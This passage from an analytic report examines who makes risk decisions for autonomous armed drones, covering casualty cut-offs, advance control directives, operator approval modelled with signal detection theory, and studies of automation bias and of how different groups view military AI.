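Before a planned airstrike, analysts estimate how many civilians it would kill, a process called collateral damage estimation. American analysts watch the target and estimate the number of people within the expected blast radius, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017).

A casualty cut-off determines who may approve a strike. If the cut-off is 2 and analysts expect 5 deaths, the request goes to a more senior officer. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes several tiers of approval, with higher ranks approving strikes with higher expected death tolls. It also reports that no fixed formula sets the cut-offs, which depend on strategy, legal advice and the subjective judgements of soldiers and officials. Because a cut-off is a risk threshold and not a legal test, a strike below it can still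 be unlawful if the target has little military value, and a strike above it can be lawful.

American cut-offs for civilian casualties have varied widely. Officials quoted in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) gave a value of zero for a target such as a lone machine gun in the desert, and 10 or more for parts of the Iraqi city of Ramadi. According to the Los Angeles Times article, the value for Afghanistan was zero because deaths from American airstrikes were damaging relations with the Afghan government. These differences reflect politics and military goals, since a civilian's death is equally serious in both countries.

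The rank required to approve a strike can also change. Fighter Sweep reported that from autumn 2015 the Pentagon gave Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the war against Islamic State, more authority to approve strikes that endangered civilians. Central Command, the headquarters above his, had previously made those decisions, and requesting its approval took time. Asked about acceptable casualties in January 2016, a coalition spokesman said that "all strikes are thoroughly reviewed and assessed", according to The World (2016).

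Some thresholds are set in words instead of numbers. For drone strikes outside active war zones, the Obama administration required "near-certainty" that no civilians would be harmed. In 2014 the White House said this standard did not apply to the bombing of Iraq and Syria. PBS reported that the Pentagon's press secretary, Rear Admiral John Kirby, said the armed forces took "extreme caution and care" but that every military operation involved risk. The Pentagon removed numerical cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, and officials later discussed whether to restore them or adopt a non-numerical alternative, according to Defense Daily.

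Reports on the war in Gaza describe a much higher limit on civilian deaths. Dorsey cites an April 2024 article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, in which an unnamed operator said that soldiers could bomb a person for having worn Hamas's uniform within roughly the previous two years, and kill 20 civilians in the same strike, "even without special permission". Israel's military responded that it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel had loosened its bombing rules. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said it had continued to follow the law.

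Dorsey objects that a fixed cut-off can replace the case-by-case judgement the law requires. Officers may stop thinking about a strike once the estimate falls below the cut-off, or let an early estimate influence them after the facts have changed. The estimates may also be too low. By April 2016 the Pentagon had acknowledged 21 civilian deaths in its campaign against Islamic State, while independent monitors put the figure above 1,000, according to The World. If analysts made similar errors before strikes, many strikes that should have been referred to a senior officer would not have been.

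A further problem is that cut-offs apply to one strike at a time, while an autonomous weapon may attack repeatedly. Suppose the hypothetical drone makes 14 attacks and each is expected to kill one civilian. Every attack falls below a cut-off of 2, yet the mission would kill about 14 civilians without any senior officer approving that total. Commanders who use cut-offs for autonomous weapons therefore need a second cut-off for the whole mission. Cut-offs are still useful for referring dangerous strikes to a more senior officer, provided that officers also judge the strikes that fall below them.

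### Making decisions in advance

A commander may have no time to adjust these limits once the drone is flying. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before the mission. The idea comes from medicine, where patients write advance care directives to say which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

To prepare the directive, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down rapid engagements and speed up long patrols so that people could follow the machine's decisions. The commander would then sign the directive, which would cover the system's capabilities, the conditions it needs, its permitted missions, the law that applies, safety procedures and who is responsible for what. It would also record the commander's goals and risk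 preferences, which could vary by mission. For example, a commander might accept losing a small reconnaissance drone to get a close look at the enemy but be much more cautious with an armed one. Investigators could later compare the directive with what the system did.

Devitt acknowledges that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients and doctors cannot foresee how an illness will develop. Devitt argues that machines are different because commanders can restrict them to a few functions and they will not change their minds. But patients often have good reason to change their minds, and a drone that cannot depart from its directive will keep following it after circumstances have made it wrong. The proposal is therefore most convincing for short missions in simple surroundings, where the commander has less to foresee.

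Under the seven principles in the CNAS paper, a decision made in advance can count as enough human judgement. Only people may decide to begin a sequence of actions that could kill. They need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful, and they remain responsible for the result. The weapon may then complete the attack without supervision, within the limits they have set. Commanders must act on any evidence that the weapon is not working as intended, and any unintended attack on noncombatants requires an investigation.

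In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should write a similar standard into policy. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgement without defining it. Deveraux proposes that lawful planning by staff trained and certified on the weapon should satisfy the requirement. Staff would complete a checklist that included flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and the longest time the weapon could operate without human contact. They would also have to explain why the mission needed an autonomous weapon, for example because the enemy was jamming communications.

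Deveraux would base the rank required to release a weapon on the risk. A division or joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones. Reserving every decision for senior commanders would make the weapons too hard to use. For the same reason, Deveraux prefers restrictions for each mission to sweeping bans. For example, a ban on attacking wheeled military vehicles that are easily confused with civilian ones would prevent many false alarms by the monograph's hypothetical drone, but it would also stop the drone from attacking any launcher mounted on a lorry.

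SIPRI's study took a stricter view, concluding that in most foreseeable combat a person would have to supervise the weapon and handle situations it could not interpret. Which view is more persuasive depends largely on where the weapon is used. The CAPTOR, an American mine from the Cold War, waited in deep water and attacked submarines without supervision. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. Planning could therefore remove most of the risk, which would not be possible on a road full of lorries.

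### Do commanders know enough to set good limits?

Commanders may not know enough about a weapon to set sensible limits on its use. GIGA states that commanders lack understanding of how such systems reach decisions, although the law holds them accountable for deploying them. The zone calculation, for example, relies on a 1 percent false-alarm rate that someone else measured. If dust raises the rate to 5 percent, the drone will produce five false alarms instead of one, and the commander may find out only after the attacks. Commanders therefore need separate rates for dust, snow and towns, not just one average, along with the number of trials behind each rate.

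Accurate figures can mislead too. In Scharre's example, a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces at each encounter, so in a campaign with 2 million encounters it would attack them about 200 times. Staff should therefore tell the commander how many mistakes to expect in a mission or campaign. Organisations can also distort the figures. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. A commander who received only an estimate like the managers' would set very different limits.

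Several proposals try to close this gap by setting out what commanders should know before using a weapon. Under the CNAS principles, commanders may authorise an attack only if they have sufficient information. An international political declaration on military AI asks commanders to take "appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this to mean that their decisions should draw on knowledge of the system's function, the target and the surroundings, and on their own training with the system. These standards give commanders grounds to refuse a weapon they know too little about, but someone still has to collect the data they need.

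Training would help commanders use the data. Deveraux recommends a formal qualification for operators, with assessed missions in simulation, and suggests AI technicians could advise the commander. Devitt also recommends training in probability. Commanders who receive a range instead of a single figure may hesitate, but research suggests that practising with uncertain information helps people decide faster under pressure.

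Deveraux also proposes a database of mishaps, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation, to pass lessons to developers, trainers and other units. Investigators could use it to discover fairly quickly that an estimated error rate was wrong. In 50 missions over similar zones, the hypothetical drone would examine about 5,000 vehicles that were not launchers. It would produce about 50 false alarms at a 1 percent false-alarm rate and about 100 at 2 percent. Investigators could easily detect that difference if they identified every vehicle the drone hit. But the drone would have attacked dozens of lorries by then, so a database cannot replace testing before use.

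Commanders can set some limits that hold whatever the drone's error rate. A drone that carries four missiles can fire at most four, whereas a limit on target type fails whenever the classifier misidentifies a target. A commander who doubts the test results can begin with few missiles, a short mission and a zone with little civilian traffic, then loosen these limits as evidence accumulates. The tighter early limits will leave some enemy launchers intact, so the commander has to decide whether possible attacks from those launchers are a greater danger than the drone's unknown faults.

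## What risk decisions are left to the operator?

Within the commander's limits, the operator still has to decide whether to trust the drone's identification of a target. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces how much the operator's work in aerial bombing has shrunk. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War helped a bombardier calculate the release point. In Vietnam an operator could point a laser at the target for the bomb to follow, and from the late 1990s an operator only had to enter coordinates. Once software also recognises the target, the operator's main remaining job is to check whether the software is right.

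### Guide, observe and terminate

Trabucco's Just Security summary gives operators three functions, each of which involves a risk decision. An operator who guides the drone away from a road that refugees have begun to use protects them but leaves part of the area unsearched. An operator who observes the drone must choose which detections to examine more closely. An operator who can terminate an attack or the whole mission must decide how much doubt justifies doing so.

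The time available depends on what the drone may do without an answer.

| Function | Drone attacks only if approved | Drone attacks unless vetoed | Drone attacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | Before launch and between requests | Before launch and between warnings | Before launch, and later if the radio link works |
| Observe | Until the operator answers or the target leaves | Until the veto period ends | Throughout the mission, with no prompt to look |
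| Terminate | By refusing, or by aborting before the missile hits | By vetoing in time, or by aborting before the missile hits | By noticing the attack and aborting it, or by stopping the next one |

These arrangements also differ in what the drone does when the operator does not respond, and whoever chooses between them can influence the result more than the operator does. At its looser setting, the drone detects 18 launchers and raises about 10 false alarms over the whole area. Suppose the operator has time to check only half of these detections, and among those approves 90 percent of the launchers and rejects 80 percent of the false alarms. If the drone needs approval, it attacks about 8 launchers and 1 other vehicle. If it attacks unless vetoed, it also attacks everything the operator did not check, for a total of about 17 launchers and 6 other vehicles.

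### When to say yes

Suppose the operator has time to check all 28. An operator who rejects 80 percent of the 10 false alarms leaves 2, while one who is rushed and rejects only 20 percent leaves 8.

The second operator may be worse at recognising launchers, or may simply be readier to say yes. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s partly to study people watching radar screens, separates these explanations. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The criterion is the operator's personal threshold, meaning how strong the evidence must be before the operator approves. If H is the share of correct recommendations that the operator approves and F is the share of wrong ones, then

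sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the operator is guessing. A positive c means reluctance to approve, and a negative c means readiness. The formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong recommendations follows two bell curves of equal width.

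The table compares four invented operators. The costs count each rejected launcher as 1 and each approved false alarm as either 1 or 10.

| Operator | Launchers approved (of 18) | False alarms approved (of 10) | d′ | c | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16.2 | 2 | 2.1 | −0.2 | 3.8 | 21.8 |
| Trusting | 18.0 | 8 | 2.1 | −1.9 | 8.0 | 80.0 |
| Rushed | 16.2 | 8 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 9.8 | 81.8 |
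| Sceptical | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 10.5 |

The careful, trusting and sceptical operators are equally good at telling launchers from lorries and differ only in how willing they are to approve. A supervisor could improve the trusting operator's results by asking for more caution. The same request would make the rushed operator reject many more launchers, because that operator can hardly tell them from other vehicles. The rushed operator needs more time or a better picture.

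The best criterion depends on how bad the operator considers a false alarm compared with a miss. If they are equally bad, the careful operator does best. If a false alarm is 10 times as bad, the sceptical operator does best, despite rejecting almost half of the drone's correct advice. Rejecting correct advice is therefore not always a sign of poor judgement.

Operators may also struggle to reach a d′ of 2.1 in practice. The classifier has already discarded the vehicles that look least like launchers, so the remaining false alarms are the most deceptive. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of a system that is meant to detect threatening ways of walking and flags a civilian with a disability. A user who shares the assumptions built into the system about what a threat looks like is likely to miss the mistake.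 An operator with separate information, such as a second camera angle, has a better chance of noticing it.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with obscured features. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

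Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among people with somewhat more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to defer rather than how often the advice misled people. Participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment, since on average they had got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing.

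In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they also counted changes to a wrong answer. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8 percent of their decisions, compared with 18 percent for the public.

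The cadets did better in practice, getting 77 percent of rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent. But the gap in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Background in AI did not predict these errors, so lessons about AI may not explain the cadets' advantage. General military training could explain it, and so could the motivation of people who expect to make such decisions in real life. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

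In two experiments from 2024, people who controlled a simulated armed drone let an AI sway them even though the researchers had warned them that its advice could be wrong. The advice was random, according to UC Merced's *Study*. The experiments may underestimate the problem because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a drone operator may see a box marked "launcher" from the start and never form an independent impression.

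Whether a study finds automation bias also depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Trained operators are more like those experts, but an operator with ten seconds per target may check as little as a hurried online worker.

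### Rejecting right advice

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

A large military study found more aversion to AI than excessive trust in it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, for which researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky,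 who worked on the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, adds that more detailed information removed the gap and that they found no automation bias (Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*).

This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to AI. But it concerns how willing they are to approve strikes, and a lower approval rate is a mistake only if the rejected strikes should have gone ahead. Soldiers may also be more careful when researchers are watching. Press reports said that Israeli operators approved some suggestions from Lavender, which identifies suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that these early reports were probably wrong, and that the way the system was used reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, commanders made the main risk decision before operators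 reviewed any suggestions.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that trainee officers largely ignored a machine's help. In 2024, 81 Australian cadets played the gunner of a remotely operated weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided in each one whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those AI software adds to objects, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

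The researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have encouraged them to trust their own judgment. The study was also small and could have missed a moderate effect. But the cadets' own judgment was not very reliable. In the clearer clips of one series, the published estimates imply that they chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time when the person held a rifle, but less than 30 percent of the time when the person held a camera.

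Kahn and colleagues report a much higher rate of aversion, about 44 percent of trials for cadets and 45 percent for the public, but those figures are probably inflated. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 trials. The AI was right in only about half of the 516, and cadets this good at the task would already have agreed with it in most of those. The count therefore appears to include trials in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer.

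### What changes an operator's threshold?

The kind of errors a machine makes affects how operators respond to it. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people a simulated drone-monitoring task with an imperfect collision warning system. Participants obeyed the warnings less when the system was prone to false alarms, and relied less on the absence of a warning when it was prone to misses.

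Developers who choose a stricter classifier setting may therefore make operators less watchful. At the stricter setting, about 14 of the hypothetical drone's 15 detections are launchers, so an operator has good reason to approve readily. Suppose operators approve 20 percent of false alarms at the looser setting, which produces 10 per mission, and 80 percent at the stricter setting, which produces one. The stricter setting then cuts false alarms by 90 percent but wrongful attacks by only 60 percent, from 2 to 0.8 per mission. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues similarly found more automation bias when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

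What operators hear about testing also affects their decisions. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was said to have undergone "extensive testing and training" as when testing was said to be still under way. The difference had little effect on the comparable members of the public. In this experiment the description had no connection with the quality of the advice, although paying attention to test results is sensible. The safety of an operator who responds to such assurances depends on how accurate they are.

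Displays can make operators more likely to approve an action without improving their judgement. In the Israeli experiments, extra detail made people as willing to act on the AI's information as on an officer's, which is an improvement only if the AI's information is as good as the officer's. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best designs made users check the evidence themselves, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. A drone's screen could show the vehicle without a label until the operator has given their own judgement. This takes time, and Greipl doubts that such safeguards will be enough.

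Automation can also weaken the checks that colleagues provide. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and they talked less before deciding.

The operator has less time to check each detection when more drones are searching. If one drone makes its 28 detections during a two-hour search, the operator receives one about every four minutes, but with ten such drones, one arrives about every 26 seconds. If each check takes 20 seconds, the operator is busy 78 percent of the time, and if detections arrive at random, there is a better than even chance that another will appear during a check. A commander who adds drones without adding operators therefore increases the risk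 of a wrongful attack, even if every drone keeps the same settings. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this concern about AI targeting at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, warning that it may move faster than people can authenticate its results.

In the nine-country study, harder images raised the rate of changed answers by only about 3.5 percentage points. Tired soldiers in danger may react quite differently. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in his Modern War Institute article that nobody yet knows how automation bias will appear under combat stress, and proposes experiments at the Army's combat training centres.

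Such exercises could measure each operator's sensitivity and criterion by mixing known false alarms with real targets, but they would need many of both. An operator who rejects 40 of 50 planted false alarms could have a true rejection rate anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent, and the ten false alarms of a single mission would give an even wider range.

### A safeguard or someone to blame?

An operator can act as a safeguard. A careful operator stops 8 of the drone's 10 wrongful attacks, and an operator can notice things that the classifier has no category for, such as a crew trying to surrender. An operator can also choose not to attack a real launcher. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons. Holding back becomes harder when a system proposes 50 targets a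 day, where analysts might once have found 100 a year.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former U.S. Army Ranger platoon leader, defends human judgement by describing one of his own failures. In Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He accepts that AI might have noticed contradictions in the reports, but argues that it cannot replace a person who infers intent in close combat. His story shows that an experienced person with several sources of information can still make the mistake that an operator is there to prevent.

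Critics reply that many operators have responsibility without control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a collision. After the 2018 Uber crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. GIGA argues that responsibility for autonomous weapons is spread across so many people that no single commander can account for all of it. Yet an organisation can cite the operator's approval as proof of human control even when the operator had no realistic chance to refuse.

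Blame can also move from the person to the machine. Hay warns that commanders who overrule an AI and are wrong may look reckless, while those who follow it can argue that they used the most advanced tool available. The same incentive could change an operator's criterion for approving the system's advice. If a unit punishes operators for overruling correct advice but excuses them for following wrong advice, approving everything is safest for their careers.

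Whether the operator is a real safeguard therefore depends on the conditions of the job. McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention* derives a legal minimum, which is that people must be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations the law of war normally places on them. Nadibaidze's *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025), part of a project that consulted 47 experts, offers a more detailed test. A person must be able to understand the system, foresee its effects and change how it is used, and must have time to deliberate. The experts also warned against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval".

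An operator meets that test, and is rightly held responsible for approving the strike, if they have a minute to decide, a clear picture of a bus beside the launcher and a working abort command. If the operator has only five seconds and a red box on a screen, they do not meet it, and much of the responsibility belongs to the people who set the veto period, designed the display and decided how many drones one person should watch. Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the system records what the operator saw and how long they had to respond.

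## Do people and organisations differ in the risk they accept?

Two operators who see the same picture and have the same time to decide may still disagree about whether to attack. Their attitudes to risk may differ, but the disagreement could also come from differences in what else they know or what they have at stake.

Suppose three officers each consider a vehicle that might be a launcher. All three are risk-neutral and count a miss as 1.

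| Officer | Probability of a launcher | Cost of a false alarm | Average cost of attacking | Average cost of holding fire | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At headquarters | 0.85 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.85 | Hold fire |
| Has a scout's report | 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.95 | Attack |
| Has troops within the launcher's range | 0.85 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.85 | Attack |

The scout's report changes the probability. The officer with troops in range considers a surviving launcher more serious, and so treats a false alarm as only 4 times as bad as a miss. A risk-averse officer could accept every figure in the scout's row and still hold fire, because attacking has a 5 percent chance of the worst outcome.

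People who tell a researcher they would not use an autonomous weapon might dislike risk, doubt the technology or worry about who would be hurt. Better information could change the minds of those who doubt the technology, but might not affect the others.

### Officers and cadets

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) offers some of the most detailed evidence, from an experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023, the officers considered versions of an imaginary war in which the Army used a new AI technology against a powerful enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, such as the technology's precision and the number of civilians who died. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

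| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, although the size of each effect depends partly on how extreme Lushenko made the change. Fully autonomous technology scored an average of 0.59, still slightly above the middle of the scale, compared with 0.68 when a person shared control.

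The officers' comments show how differently people in one profession can set their limits. One wanted accuracy above 95 percent from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable. Another would accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers. A third wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Lushenko told the officers how many people had died, so the experiment measured their reactions to known outcomes rather than to the chance of those outcomes. An officer may also use a weapon without trusting it much if the alternatives are worse.

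*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Galliott and Wyatt, reports a 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy about their willingness to deploy alongside potentially lethal robots. The vast majority would deploy with robots under human control. When the robot could decide how to use force in a predefined area without direct oversight, 51.7 percent were willing or somewhat willing.

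The most autonomous robot could set its own tasks in any environment and learn from its mistakes. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy with it, but their figures for the three services imply that about 47 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. The hypothetical drone is much more like the robot that worked in a predefined area, which a slim majority accepted.

The share of trainees unwilling to deploy with the most autonomous robot was 41.9 percent in the Navy, 48.2 percent in the Army and 50 percent in the Air Force. With roughly 180 Navy and 270 Air Force respondents, the gap of 8 percentage points between those two services could be due to chance. The trainees had also done most of their training together, so the cultures of their services had had little time to affect them.

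American cadets appear to be warier of AI than civilians. Kahn and colleagues asked both groups whether they agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, then subtracted the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. The result was −6.9 among West Point cadets and +26.6 among civilians of similar age and education. Cadets also worried more about AI's dangers, even though they were more likely to see beneficial uses for it. Military training may explain only part of the gap, because the civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets answered in 2025, when many more people had used AI.

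### Engineers and the public

In 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed 164 AI professionals at American companies. Its paper *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* reports that 38 percent were positive about working on Defense Department projects and 40 percent were neutral. Only 7 percent felt extremely negative.

The same comparison covers a larger survey of 1,178 software engineers by the research organisation RAND. Most were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision. Their comfort also varied with how destructive the action was and how far from the battlefield it took place. The sample included defence contractors and Silicon Valley employees, and ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon,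 Silicon Valley* reports that the two groups' attitudes were more similar than different.

Only 1.4 percent of the people CSET contacted and 1.1 percent of those RAND contacted replied. Engineers who object to military work may have ignored the surveys or been especially keen to answer, and either could have skewed the results considerably.

Engineers who object to building weapons can work elsewhere, so those who choose the drone's threshold are probably more comfortable with weapons than the average engineer. Some commercial AI firms cite their employees' or investors' ethical concerns as a reason to avoid defence contracts, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). These engineers may still be strict about errors, since someone can approve of a weapon and insist that it work properly.

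Surveys of willingness to do military work reveal little about how often respondents think a weapon may be wrong. In CSET's survey (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), one respondent gave "cool projects" as the most convincing reason to accept a Pentagon contract, while another gave "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine" as the most convincing reason to refuse one. These answers came from opposite extremes. The most common reason for refusing was causing harm, which 59 percent of respondents named.

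Members of the public, like the engineers, are most uneasy about unsupervised lethal force. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, who rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). A defence system that destroyed enemy units without human intervention received the lowest average rating in every country, but that rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

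People who considered AI more dangerous to society were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may believe their country needs a technology this powerful. Someone can therefore perceive a large risk and still be willing to accept it.

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, and differences between people within the same country accounted for the rest. Support was higher in China and Taiwan than in the European countries. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive, which suggests that a perceived threat changes what people think is at stake.

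American polls also show that support for AI weapons depends heavily on the question. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in which 39 percent supported developing AI weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent if another country was developing them. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll of 1,976 adults, 49 percent favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21 percent favoured deployment.

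A month later, 66 percent of about 2,200 adults wanted the military to have safeguards against both domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026). The question came from an advocacy group and combined two issues, so the result cannot show how many people were worried about weapons.

### Are engineers cautious and commanders bold?

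No published study appears to have put the same questions about risk to developers, commanders and operators. The existing surveys used different questions, so nobody can say how far apart the groups are, or whether engineers want to keep testing while commanders want to get on with the mission, as people often assume.

| Group | What researchers asked | Response to full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Senior American officers | How much do you trust this technology? | 0.59 out of 1 |
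| Australian trainee officers | Would you deploy alongside it? | About 47 percent unwilling |
| American software engineers | Are you comfortable with its unsupervised use of lethal force? | 71 percent uncomfortable |
| Public in nine countries | Is this use appropriate? | Lowest-rated of six uses |

The 71 percent and the 47 percent come from different questions, so they don't show that engineers are more cautious than soldiers. The engineers were judging whether AI should kill without supervision, while the trainees were deciding whether to go into combat beside a robot and were also thinking about their own safety.

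There is little evidence that commanders are especially willing to accept risk. Senior officers lost trust in a technology when it killed many civilians or acted with full autonomy. Lushenko notes that military organisations tend to be conservative about new technology, especially when it threatens their existing missions. He also cites research in which senior British officers considered largely the same factors as the Americans. Engineers were comfortable with most military uses of AI. Both officers and engineers had reservations about machines that kill without supervision, but views varied widely within each group.

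Commanders could still be bolder in ways that these surveys did not measure. They might, for example, accept a higher false-alarm rate when their own troops are in danger. To find out, researchers could show all three groups the same cases, with the same probabilities and consequences. They would need about 390 people in each group to have a good chance of telling a group at 50 percent from one at 60 percent. To get that many engineers at RAND's response rate, they would have to invite about 35,000.

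### How to measure a risk attitude

Even that study would measure which risks people accept, not their underlying risk attitude. Economists often measure attitudes with lottery questions. For example, they might offer someone a choice between a certain $50 and a 50 percent chance of $120, then change the certain amount until the person has no preference. If the person has no preference at $50, which is $10 less than the gamble's average payoff, they are risk-averse. With the exponential utility function, their risk-aversion coefficient is about 0.0057 per dollar.

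The figure applies to dollars, and no accepted method converts it into launchers or civilian lives. The question also gives exact odds, which commanders rarely have, and the money is often hypothetical.

Researchers can measure people's attitudes to risk by offering them choices between lotteries, asking how willing they are to take risks in general, or observing what they do. These methods can give different results for the same person. Clatterbuck and colleagues concluded from research in behavioural economics that real choices are a better guide to these attitudes than hypothetical ones, and that people's descriptions of their general attitude and past behaviour are more reliable than their choices between lotteries.

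However, it is hard to infer an officer's attitude to risk from real choices in war. An officer who approved nine of ten proposed strikes may be risk-seeking, or may have received unusually good intelligence. A training exercise can separate these explanations by giving every officer the same information and the same stakes. If two options have the same average loss, as the two convoy roads do, an officer's choice between them is some evidence of their attitude to risk.

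People's attitudes to risk depend on the subject, so a result from one kind of exercise may not apply to another. In *Understanding Risk Preference and Risk Perception*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 406 people about self-driving cars and recommendation algorithms. Social and economic groups differed in how risk-averse or risk-seeking they were, and the pattern changed between the two technologies. Similarly, an officer who takes risks with expensive drones may be very careful with civilians' lives, so armed forces would need to measure the two attitudes separately.

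People also tolerate different levels of risk from autonomous systems on different missions, according to 12 experts interviewed by Seraphin and Miles for *Toward a Balanced Approach*. The experts came from industry and universities, and many had held senior posts in government or the military. They complained that policy debates rarely use realistic missions as examples. A survey that asks about "autonomous weapons" in general has the same weakness, because one respondent may imagine a ship shooting down missiles and another a drone over a city.

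### What organisations reward

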